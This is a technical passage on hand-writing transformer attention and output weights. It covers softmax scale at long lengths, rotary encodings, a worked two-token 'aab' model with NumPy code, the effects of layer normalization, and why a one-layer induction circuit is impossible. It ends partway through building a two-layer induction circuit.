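$$a = \frac{e^{s+D}}{e^{s+D} + (n-1)e^s} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-D}}$$

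Solving for $D$ gives the gap that a chosen weight requires:

$$D = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a weight of 99%, the second term is 4.6. The first term grows slowly and without bound as the input gets longer.

| Visible positions | Gap needed for 99% | Weight on the target if the gap stays at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.803 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.288 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 0.039 |
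| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.004 |

A head that works almost perfectly on five tokens therefore gives the target less than a third of its attention at 1,000 tokens. The weights are the same, but there are more wrong positions, and the small shares of attention they receive add up.

Breaking ties requires far larger scores. If a token has occurred several times before, all the copies score the same and the head averages them. To pick the latest one, Yang and colleagues add a small term of $-1/j$ to the score at position $j$, multiplied by the gap between matches and non-matches so that it can't lift a non-match above a match. If that gap is 1, the scores of copies at positions 99 and 100 differ by only $1/99 - 1/100$, or about 0.0001, so making them differ by 6 requires multiplying all the scores by about 59,000.

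### Why a fixed scale fails on long inputs

Trained heads lose precision too. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, none of the $n$ positions can get a weight above $e^\delta/n$. They also proved that such a $\delta$ exists for every head in a transformer whose inputs come from a finite set of vectors. They trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at that size but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

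The spread of scores in real models is modest. When Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Google's Gemma 7B, the average spread over its heads was 5.82. With that spread, no single token out of 4,000 can receive more than about 8% of a head's attention. Some heads had much larger spreads, up to 32.74, which is ample for sharp attention. Veličković and colleagues suggest that noisy training labels discourage very large weights and that the gradient may vanish once attention is fairly sharp, but neither limit applies to hand-written weights.

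Yang and colleagues give three remedies, one of which relies on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so if the gap $D$ is large enough, $e^{-D}$ rounds to zero and the target gets a weight of exactly 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this takes a gap of about 104.

Another option is to fix a maximum length $N$ in advance and multiply $W_Q$ by $\ln(8N)$ divided by the original gap, which makes the new gap $D = \ln(8N)$. They show that the total error in the weights across all positions is at most $2ne^{-D}$, which this choice keeps below a quarter. If the values are all 0 or 1, a feed-forward layer can then round the output to the correct value. For 1,000 positions, the new gap is 9.0 and the formula above puts 89% of the attention on the target, which is less than 99% but enough for the rounding to work.

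Their remaining remedy makes the position codes themselves grow. Let the stream hold the numbers $(1, i, i^2)$ at position $i$, and leave out the scale for the moment:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} -1&1\\1&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\2&0\\0&-1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_i k_j^\top = 2(i-1)j - j^2$$

At position 5, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15, so the head attends most to position 4. The score falls with the square of the distance from the target, so only the target's immediate neighbours score close to it. Multiplying the scores by 5.3 therefore puts 99% of the attention on the previous position, however long the input is. The proof by Veličković and colleagues doesn't apply, because the position codes have no upper limit. In practice, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to $4{,}096^2$, so rounding errors begin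 to threaten the gap of 1 between the top score and its neighbours at around position 4,096.

The comparison with one-hot positions shows that the scale depends on the number of competitors close to the top as well as on length. Hayase and Karakida (2026) generalize this in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. They count the competitors within each distance of the highest score and use those counts to derive how fast the scale must grow. This explains why earlier work arrived at different rules, ranging from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$.

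Newer architectures often build in a scale that grows. *Scalable Softmax* (2025), as described in *TabICLv2* (2026), multiplies the scores by $s \log n$ and learns a separate $s$ for each head. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), on a task with tables of cards, a fixed scale tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and one tuned for 32 failed at 256 or more. A scale that grew with the logarithm of the number of competitors worked at every size up to the largest, 364 cards.

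The same rule shouldn't apply to every head. *AdaRoPE* (2026) proves that as the input grows, a head that retrieves one item must keep attending to the same number of tokens, while a head that averages the whole input must attend to proportionally more. Another option is to replace softmax with the function in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), which can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them needn't reduce the target's weight.

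### An adjective looking for its noun

The grammar head in *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* combines a content match with a default. It has no causal mask, because an English adjective usually comes before its noun and has to attend forwards. Its queries and keys use five orthogonal directions, $x_1$ to $x_5$. An adjective has the query $x_1$ and a noun has the key $x_1$, so their score is 1. Three more directions match adverbs to verbs, adjectives and other adverbs. For the default, the start and end markers of a sentence have the key $x_5$, and every word that isn't an adjective or adverb has the query $2x_5$.

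The head writes "licensed" when it attends to a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and nothing when it attends to a marker, pronoun or article. In "she saw a red apple", the word "red" scores 1 with "apple" and 0 with everything else. Multiplying the scores by MadHatter's large constant puts almost all the attention on "apple", so the head writes "licensed" at "red".

In "she saw a red", the word "red" should fall back on a marker but can't. Its query is $x_1$ alone, with no $x_5$ component, and the sentence contains no noun, so all six scores for "red" are 0, and no constant can change that. Attention is therefore uniform. The words "saw" and "red" get a sixth each, so "red" ends up one third licensed, although the post gives the result as 0.

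The full program also has a position term that raises each word's score with the next word. MadHatter leaves this term out of the worked example as unnecessary. In this sentence, the token after "red" is the end marker, so the position term could produce the right answer, and the program may work even though the printed explanation doesn't. MadHatter does say that the head needs the position term when a sentence has two nouns, because the adjective would otherwise score the same with both.

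Giving adjectives a weak version of the default repairs the example without using position. If the query of "red" is $x_1 + 0.5x_5$, the scores are:

| Attended token | Key | "she saw a red apple", original | "she saw a red", original | "she saw a red apple", repaired | "she saw a red", repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| she | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
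| saw | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | $x_1$ | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| end marker | $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a constant of 12, "red" is 0.995 licensed in the complete sentence and 0.002 in the incomplete one.

### Splitting attention between two positions

Sometimes a head should combine two positions. An assignment for a Stanford course on language processing, Stanford's *Self-Attention and Transformers* (2026), has students design such a head and then find its weakness. All keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. To average positions $a$ and $b$, the query is the sum of their keys times a large number, $q = \lambda(k_a + k_b)$. Both positions then score $\lambda$, the others score 0, and each target gets a weight of

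$$\frac{1}{2 + (n-2)e^{-\lambda}}$$

which approaches one half as $\lambda$ grows.

The assignment then makes the keys slightly random. Very small noise has little effect. But if $k_a$ keeps its direction and its length changes to $g$, its score becomes $\lambda g$ while the score of $b$ remains $\lambda$, so their weights are in the ratio $e^{\lambda(g-1)}$ to 1. The large $\lambda$ that keeps attention off the wrong positions also magnifies any difference between the two right ones.

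With 1,000 positions, $\lambda$ must be about 10.8 for the two targets together to receive 99% of the attention. If $k_a$ is then 2% too long, the split moves from 50:50 to about 55:45. At 10% it is 75:25, and at 50% $b$ receives almost no attention. In the assignment the length has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the output is usually close to one of the two values instead of halfway between them.

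Using two heads solves most of the problem. One has the query $\lambda k_a$ and the other $\lambda k_b$ (using the keys' average directions), and the model averages their outputs. In each head, the target key's score only has to exceed scores of 0. At $\lambda = 11.5$ and 1,000 positions, a key that is 10% too short lowers the weight on $a$ from 99% to 97% and doesn't affect the other head. Two heads don't fix every sample, because the assignment's noise reverses the direction of $k_a$ in about 8% of them, which students may ignore.

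Keys made from one-hot codes all have the same length, so the balance in a one-layer hand-written model is exact. The balance is fragile when the keys come from an earlier head, which might write 0.95 where the design assumes 1. Stanford notes that layer normalization before attention makes large differences in key length less likely.

### What rotary position encoding changes

With rotary position embedding, the stream contains no position code for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to read. The rotation turns each pair of numbers in a query or key by $g$ radians per position, with a different speed $g$ for each pair. A previous-token head therefore needs queries and keys that are the same for every token. With one-hot tokens, every row of each matrix is the same:

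$$W_Q = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} \cos g & -\sin g \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ \cos g & -\sin g \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query starts one step behind the key. After the rotations, their score is $c\cos(g(i-1-j))$, exactly as with sine and cosine positions.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that this construction can put as much weight on the previous token as one likes, for sequences up to any fixed length. They also proved that a head without any position encoding can't do this, because repeated tokens would have identical keys and the head couldn't prefer one copy over another. In Gemma 7B they found previous-token heads that rely on the fastest pairs, a construction they call strikingly similar.

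Content matching gets harder because the rotation also changes the scores of matching tokens. On a pair that turns by one radian per token, a copy of the current token three positions back scores $-0.99c$, worse than a token that doesn't match. The match therefore has to use slow pairs. The slowest usually turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so a copy scores $0.995c$ at 1,000 tokens back but only $0.54c$ at 10,000. Barbero and colleagues proved that no head with a single rotating pair can reliably pick out a token by its content once the input is long enough.

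They therefore tried leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. In models with 2 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text. On a second dataset, the difference was negligible (6.443 against 6.442). They tested only inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, lengths at which slow pairs have barely begun to cause problems.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) defines what it means for a head to attend by position or by content and proves that the two behaviours exclude each other. A head can still use both kinds of information. For example, Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. They believe the head uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe in the previous position and slow pairs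 to attend to BOS by default. A person could write the same head by combining the patterns above.

Rotary encoding rotates only the queries and keys, so the values contain no position information. Position can affect where a head attends, but the head can't copy the position of the token it attends to. One of the designs in the Transformer Circuits Thread exercises requires the head to copy that position.

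## Writing the value and output matrices, with a complete one-head model

Once a head attends to the right positions, a person still has to choose what it adds to the residual stream. As with the queries and keys, they can write down the combined matrix, called the OV matrix, and then split it into $W_V$ and $W_O$.

### What an OV matrix can do

Each row of the OV matrix belongs to a place in the attended token's stream, and each column to a place in the current token's stream. A 1 in row 0 and column 8 copies whatever the attended token has in place 0 into place 8 of the current token. (Places count from 0 here, as in code.)

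One of the Transformer Circuits Thread exercises is to write a head of width 4 that copies places 0–3 into places 8–11 of a stream of 16 numbers. In blocks of 4 × 4, a solution is

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I\\0\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&I&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&I&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the head gives all its attention to a token whose stream begins with 3, 0, 1, 5, it adds those four numbers to places 8–11 of the current token's stream. If it gives that token 90% of its attention and the other 10% to a token whose stream begins with four zeros, it adds 2.7, 0, 0.9 and 4.5.

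The head adds its output to whatever is already in places 8–11, so the result is a clean copy only if those places held zero. Yang and colleagues note that in most theoretical constructions each layer writes only to places that still hold zero. The model then resembles a simple program that sets each variable once and can read it at any later step.

With small changes, the identity block can transform the numbers instead of just copying them. Reordering its columns reorders the numbers, and multiplying it by −1 subtracts them. A column containing a 1 and a −1 replaces two numbers with their difference. Yang and colleagues show that an attention layer's weights can absorb any linear recoding before or after the layer. The OV matrix cannot perform non-linear recodings, such as writing a 1 only if two places both hold a 1.

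The head changes the predictions directly by writing to directions in the residual stream that the unembedding reads. The product $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ is a table with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token the model might predict. Each entry is the amount the head adds to the logit of the column's token when it attends only to the row's token.

### A model that continues "aabaab…"

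The model in *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* has one head and a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. Vogel first considered the sequence "abab…", in which the current token alone is enough to predict the next one. In "aabaab…", the model needs the last two tokens and should predict b after "aa" and a after "ab" or "ba".

The model sees at most five tokens, and its stream has eight places. Places 0–4 hold a one-hot code for the position, place 5 holds a 1 if the token is a, and place 6 holds a 1 if it is b. Place 7 is empty. For the input "aabaa", the five rows of the stream are

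$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head is as wide as the stream, so all four of its matrices are 8 × 8. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero except for a 5 × 5 block in the top left corner:

$$W_Q:\; 1024\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K:\; I$$

Each key is the position's own code. Each query is the sum of two codes, one for the current position and one for the position before it. Both positions score $1024/\sqrt 8 \approx 362$ and all others score 0, so the attention pattern is

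$$A = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only non-zero entries of $W_V$ are a 1 in row 5 and a −1 in row 6, both in the last column, so an a has value +1 and a b has value −1. The head's output $z$ is the average of the last two values, which is 1 after "aa" and 0 after "ab" or "ba".

$W_O$ turns this number into a prediction. Its last row has −1,024 in place 5 and +1,024 in place 6, and the output bias adds another 1,024 to place 5. Together, the head and bias add $1024(1-z)$ to place 5 and $1024z$ to place 6. The unembedding is the transpose of the token embedding, so it reads the logit of a from place 5 and the logit of b from place 6.

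| Text so far | $z$ | Logit of a | Logit of b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | b |
| aa | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | b |
| aab | 0 | 1,024 | 1 | a |
| aaba | 0 | 1,025 | 0 | a |
| aabaa | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | b |

The first row can't be wrong, because the sequence may begin anywhere and a single a could come before either token.

In terms of the token table, full attention to an "a" lowers the logit of "a" by 1,024 and raises the logit of "b" by 1,024. Full attention to a "b" does the reverse. After "ab" or "ba", the two effects cancel, and the bias makes the model predict "a".

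Seven places are enough for the model, though Vogel picked eight arbitrarily and reports that it needed exactly that many. Place 7 of the stream stays zero throughout, because the number $z$ exists only inside the head, in the last place of its value vectors. Any other place in those vectors could hold $z$ just as well.

### Why the output is so large

The stream still contains the current token when it reaches the unembedding. Since the unembedding is the transposed embedding, this adds 1 to the current token's logit, which slightly favors repeating it. Vogel chose an output scale of 1,024 to outweigh this effect.

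If we write $L$ for the output scale, the lead of b over a is

$$\text{logit}_b - \text{logit}_a = L(2z-1) \mp 1$$

with a minus sign if the current token is a and a plus sign if it is b. After "aa" the lead is $L-1$. After "ab" it is $-(L-1)$, and after "ba" it is $-(L+1)$. Any $L$ above 1 therefore makes the right token the most likely one. At $L = 2$, the model gives the right token a probability of 73% after "aa" and "ab", and at $L = 10$ about 99.99%. The full 1,024 is only a convenient way to make the probabilities round to 0 and 1.

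In *The Art of Transformer Programming*, Leviathan (2022) calls this method "messy cleanup". The booklet gives hand-written weights for programs such as sorting and decimal addition. Its simplest program prints "Hello World!" using no layers. Each position's embedding is the next character's embedding times 1,000,000, so the current character hardly affects the output.

Another solution is to avoid the occupied places. The head could write $z$ into place 7, which is empty, and a separate unembedding could read the logit of b from there. If the logit of a were a constant 0.5, no large number would be needed.

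### Testing the model

Vogel tested the model on the beginnings of a string of ten "aab"s, from two tokens up to 28, and it predicted the next token correctly in all 27 cases. This test is weaker than it sounds because the model uses only the last five tokens. The 27 cases therefore contain just six of the 62 possible inputs of one to five tokens: "aa", "aab", "aaba", "aabaa", "abaab" and "baaba".

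Vogel also tried inputs that can't occur in the sequence. Given "bbbbb", the model continued with "aabaabaaba", returning to the pattern immediately. The design did not cover two b's in a row, but the weights make the model predict b if the last two tokens are both a, and a otherwise. After "bb", $z$ is −1, so the logit of a is 2,048 and the logit of b is −1,023.

The model is an inefficient way to implement that rule. Vogel estimates that it takes about 4,000 arithmetic operations per predicted token, and gives an assembly program for the same rule that needs eight instructions.

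### Lowering the query scale

Since every weight is known, we can work out what any change will do before making it. The 1,024 in $W_Q$ has a different job from the one in $W_O$, namely to keep attention on the last two tokens. Let $E = e^{c/\sqrt 8}$ for a query scale $c$. With five tokens, each of the last two gets a weight of $E/(2E+3)$ and each of the others $1/(2E+3)$. For "aabaa", the head's average is then

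$$z = \frac{2E + 1 + 1 - 1}{2E+3} = \frac{2E+1}{2E+3}$$

The table shows how this and two other averages change, with the output scale still at 1,024.

| Query scale | $z$ for "aabaa" | $z$ for "aaba" | $z$ for "bbbaa" | Test score | Continuation of "bbbbb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27 of 27 | aabaabaaba |
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.146 | 0.592 | 27 of 27 | aabaabaaba |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.413 | −0.026 | 27 of 27 | aaaabbaaaa |
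| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 27 of 27 | aaaabbaaaa |

The model still gets every test case right with a query scale of 0, which spreads attention evenly over all visible tokens. The prediction depends only on whether $z$ is above or below a half, and in the test sequence the overall share of a's happens to fall on the right side. With even attention and five tokens, the model predicts b whenever at least four of them are a.

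The model gets the input "aaba" right only by chance. Its $z$ is exactly 0.5, so the head and bias add 512 to both logits. The leftover copy of the current token, which the output scale was supposed to outweigh, then breaks the tie by raising the logit for "a" to 513.

The change shows up on the prompt "bbbbb" because its continuation passes through inputs such as "bbbaa", where the last two tokens differ from the overall average. The input "bbbaa" is the hardest for the original rule, and $z$ exceeds a half there only if $E$ is above 4.5, which requires a query scale of about 4.25. From that scale up, the model follows the rule for all inputs of two to five tokens.

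A test on the training task alone couldn't distinguish the mechanism "are the last two both a?" from "are nearly all of them a?". Someone who found this head in a trained network and knew only its test score could easily describe it wrongly.

### Changing the values and the output

The next table gives the logits of a and b for five-token inputs from the sequence, listed by their last two tokens. The query scale is 1,024 again.

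| Change | After "aa" | After "ab" | After "ba" | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1024) | (1024, 1) | (1025, 0) | 27 of 27 |
| Opposite value signs | (2049, −1024) | (1024, 1) | (1025, 0) | 18 of 27 |
| Output scale of 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 18 of 27 |
| Output scale of 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 27 of 27 |
| No output bias | (−1023, 1024) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 18 of 27 |

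Swapping the value signs changes only one of the three predictions. The average after "ab" or "ba" is 0, so swapping the signs leaves it unchanged. The model now predicts a after everything except "bb", so it continues "aabaa" with a's forever and "bbbbb" with b's forever. Reversing the signs in $W_O$ as well would restore the original predictions, because the two minus signs cancel in the OV matrix.

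With an output scale of 1 in both $W_O$ and the bias, the head's output is exactly as strong as the leftover copy of the current token. After "aa", the head favours b and the copy favours a, so they tie. They also tie after "ab", where the head favours a and the copy favours b. Vogel's code breaks ties by picking the first token in the vocabulary, which is a, so it always predicts a.

Without the bias, the head adds nothing after a mixed pair. The answer then depends only on the copy of the current token, so it is right after "ba" but wrong after "ab".

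All three failures score 18 of 27, for three different reasons. The logits show which is which.

### Adding a second head

The code below builds the same model as a layer with two heads of width 8 and sets the second head to zero. `q` is the query scale and `L` is the output scale, so you can repeat the experiments above by changing them.

```python
import numpy as np

q, L = 1024, 1024
W_E = np.zeros((2, 8))
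W_E[0, 5] = W_E[1, 6] = 1           # tokens: a = 0, b = 1
pos = np.eye(5, 8)                  # one-hot position codes

W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O = (np.zeros((2, 8, 8)) for _ in range(4))
W_Q[0, :5, :5] = q * (np.eye(5) + np.eye(5, k=-1))
W_K[0, :5, :5] = np.eye(5)
W_V[0, 5, 7], W_V[0, 6, 7] = 1, -1
W_O[0, 7, 5], W_O[0, 7, 6] = -L, L
b_O = np.zeros(8)
b_O[5] = L

def logits(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
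    x = W_E[tokens] + pos[:n]
    out = x + b_O
    for h in range(2):
        s = (x @ W_Q[h]) @ (x @ W_K[h]).T / np.sqrt(8)
        s[np.triu_indices(n, 1)] = -np.inf
        a = np.exp(s - s.max(axis=1, keepdims=True))
        a /= a.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
        out = out + a @ x @ W_V[h] @ W_O[h]
    return out @ W_E.T

print(logits([0, 0, 1, 0, 0]))
```

The logits for "aabaa" are the same five pairs as in the one-head model, because the second head's OV matrix is zero.

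The spare head could remove the current token's code from the stream exactly. Leviathan's "proper cleanup" uses a head that attends only to its own position and subtracts what it finds there. To do this here, the second head would need $1024I$ and $I$ in the position blocks of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and an OV matrix with −1 on the diagonal for places 5 and 6. With an output scale of 1, the logits would then be (0, 1) after "aa" and (1, 0) after "ab" or "ba". This takes up a whole head, unless the model already has one that attends to its own position. Yang and colleagues do the same in a feed-forward layer, with extra units that compute $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ and subtract it.

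### Five positions in a head of width 4

Two heads of width 8 are unusually wide for a stream of eight numbers. By convention, head widths add up to the stream width, so a trained model would normally give each head a width of 4. Leviathan generally doesn't follow this convention, and this model's keys don't fit in a width of 4.

Five non-zero keys cannot all be at right angles to each other in a four-dimensional space. Stack the keys as the rows of a 5 × 4 matrix $K$, so that the entries of $KK^\top$ are the dot products between keys. If all five keys were at right angles, this 5 × 5 matrix would have non-zero numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank would be 5. But its rank is at most 4, because $K$ has only four columns.

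Cutting off the fifth column of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ lowers the test score to 19 of 27, and all eight errors are five-token inputs that end in "ab". The fifth position's key becomes zero, so at the last of five tokens the head attends only to the token before it. After "abaab", that token is an a, and the model wrongly predicts b.

The head can still do its job at width 4, because nothing requires the keys to be at right angles. The scores only have to be equal for the last two positions and clearly lower for the rest. Numbering the positions from 1, let the row of $W_Q$ for position $i$ and the row of $W_K$ for position $j$ begin with

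$$1024\,(2i-1,\ -1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (j,\ j^2)$$

The score is then proportional to $(2i-1)j - j^2$. At position 5, this gives 8, 14, 18, 20 and 20 for positions 1 to 5, so the last two positions tie for the highest score. The last two positions also tie at positions 2 to 4. The values need only one number, so $W_V$ and $W_O$ fit easily. This version uses two of the head's four query and key dimensions and produces the same logits as the original.

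### What layer normalization does to the numbers

Vogel removed layer normalization to keep the matrices as easy-to-follow zeros and ones. Each row of $X$ has two 1s and six 0s, so normalization would have turned the 1s into 1.732 and the 0s into −0.577, as in the example in the first section.

The values would still have worked after this. A value is place 5 minus place 6, so the shared offset cancels and +1 and −1 become +2.309 and −2.309. The queries would have failed, because when a 0 becomes −0.577, the row of $W_Q$ it multiplies starts to affect the query. Each entry of a query changes in proportion to the sum of its column in $W_Q$. The first four columns each contain 1,024 twice, but the fifth contains it only once.

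An irregularity in $W_Q$ that had no effect before now causes errors. At position 5, the query entries for positions 4 and 5 used to be equal, but now they are 1.155 and 1.732 times 1,024. After multiplication by the keys and division by $\sqrt 8$, the score for position 5 is about 483 higher than the score for position 4, so the last token attends only to itself. The model then predicts b after "baaba" and gets 19 of 27 right.

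Layer normalization has a learned gain and offset for each coordinate, and Vogel points out that these could undo the normalization. In this model, a gain of 0.433 and an offset of 0.25 exactly undo the normalization before the head, because all the rows have the same mean and standard deviation. Vogel found it easier to remove the layers than to adjust the constants after every unrelated edit.

Many models also normalize the stream just before the unembedding, which would leave the most likely token unchanged here but limit the model's confidence. In a vector of eight numbers where one is far larger than the rest, normalization always produces about 2.65 for the large one and −0.38 for the others. The right token would then lead by about 3 and have a probability of about 95%, however large the output scale. If more layers follow, large outputs also make the position harder to read. After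 normalization, the 1 that marks the position would differ from a 0 by only 0.003, so a later head would need enormous weights to detect it.

Leviathan keeps layer normalization and uses codes that it leaves unchanged. A vector of $d$ numbers passes through unchanged if the numbers sum to 0 and their squares sum to $d$, so the stream can be built from blocks that each meet this condition. A block of two numbers can hold only $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, but the possible blocks of three form a circle, which has room for as many positions or tokens as numerical precision allows. Unused places can't be filled with zeros, so Leviathan fills them with padding of width $k$, which has one entry of $\sqrt{k-1}$ and $k-1$ entries of $-1/\sqrt{k-1}$.

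Yang and colleagues give a simpler method that works for any code. They store every number together with its negative, so the mean is 0 and normalization can only rescale the vector. The "aab" model would need 16 places instead of eight, and normalization before the head would exactly double every number. The last two positions would still tie, and halving $W_V$ would correct the values.

Layer normalization can also be removed from trained models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed it from versions of GPT-2 up to the largest, GPT-2 XL, because it makes models harder to interpret. According to a summary with the same title, they replaced the standard deviation with a constant average, one group of normalization layers at a time, while training the model further on its original data. With a constant divisor, each component's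 direct effect on the logits can be calculated exactly. In the "aab" model, the standard deviation before the head is already the same for every input, so fixing it would change nothing.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) argues that normalization is crucial to what the next attention layer can express, as well as stabilizing training. One reason is that when keys differ in length, some may be impossible to select. For example, if a head of width 1 has the keys −1, 1 and 3, a positive query scores highest with 3 and a negative one with −1, so no query can select the middle key. If the keys all have the same length and point in different directions, each one is the best match for a query in its own direction. One-hot keys already have this property, so the "aab" model keeps it without normalization.

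## Joining two hand-written heads into an induction circuit

The "aab" model can continue only the pattern its weights describe, whereas induction can continue any passage that has appeared before. If the text contains "A B" and the current token is another A, an induction circuit predicts B. A hand-written version needs only two heads, but they must be in different layers.

### Why one head can't do it

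In "A B C A", the last token should attend to B because an A comes before it. In a one-layer model, the score for B is $x_4 W_Q W_K^\top x_2^\top$ divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $x_4$ holds the codes for A and position 4, and $x_2$ holds the codes for B and position 2. Neither vector depends on the token at position 1, so B gets the same score if that token is a C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are needed because B and the second A initially have no information in common.

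A cleverer choice of weights doesn't help. Consider four sequences that all end in A:

| Sequence | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| A B D C A | B |
| A C D B A | C |
| D B A C A | C |
| D C A B A | B |

Each position in a sequence contributes $e^{\text{score}}$ times the amount its token adds to the logit of B minus the logit of C. The head favors B if these contributions sum to a positive number and C if they sum to a negative one, since dividing by the softmax denominator doesn't change the sign. Each contribution depends on only one token and its position, because the last token is always A. The two sequences that should give B contain, between them, the same tokens in the same positions as the two that should give C. Both pairs therefore have the same combined total, which would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second.

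The current token's own effect on the logits can't make the head work, because that effect is the same in all four sequences, and multiplying it by the softmax denominator only gives another sum with one term per position.

This cancellation comes from *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026), which uses it for other tasks. It holds at any width and numerical precision, but it assumes that the unembedding reads the head's output directly. A feed-forward layer in between could in principle get around it, because with unlimited precision, attention could encode the whole input in one number, and a large enough feed-forward layer could then compute anything from that number (*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, 2024).

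Trained one-layer models sometimes come close to induction when the current token hints at which earlier token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this for names such as "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph". This works because the weights can store the link between "R" and " Ralph", whereas induction has to work for token pairs that the model has never seen.

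### How large a single layer would have to be

A layer with many heads can do induction on short inputs. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough to compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. The cost on long inputs is the subject of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They prove that if a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, a stream of width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, and does induction on every sequence of length $n$, then

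$$h \, m \, p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. This is true even with only three different tokens. The theorem allows any position encoding and any function for decoding the output, so a feed-forward layer after the attention doesn't help.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. Any message that works for every choice must contain at least $k$ bits. They now form the sequence

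$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \text{?}$$

in which Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" just before the bit he wants and to 0 everywhere else. Induction on the final "?" gives exactly that bit. In one layer, each head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions, so Alice can compute her part of each sum without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends him rounded versions, which take a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, and Bob adds his own part. If $hmp$ were too small, Alice would have sent $k$ bits in a message that is too short to hold them.

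Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width if the precision grows with $\log n$, so the gap between one layer and two is exponential. It matters only for very long inputs. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had 12 heads, a stream of width 768 and inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 294,912 and Alice has 1,023 bits to send, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction in a model of that size.

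Later results drop the limit on precision, but for different tasks. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* covers function composition, where the result of one lookup is used for another. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that one layer with $k$ heads can't do induction with $k+1$ hops, where each token found becomes the next one to look up. For ordinary one-hop induction, their theorem implies only that at least one head is necessary, which is why the four sequences above are useful.

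Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) show in *Indexing* that one softmax layer of fixed size can look up a position, outputting the $i$-th of $n$ bits if the last token encodes $i$. In induction, the last token instead encodes the content of the target's neighbor, so an earlier layer has to give each token information about its neighbor.

### The two heads

The circuit below takes inputs of up to five tokens, drawn from BOS, A, B and C. Its residual stream has 17 dimensions in four blocks: four for the token code, five for the position code, four for scratch space and four for the prediction. The last two blocks start at zero, and the unembedding reads only the prediction block. As before, $c$ is the score of a full match.

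A previous-token head in layer 1 copies the preceding token's code into the scratch space:

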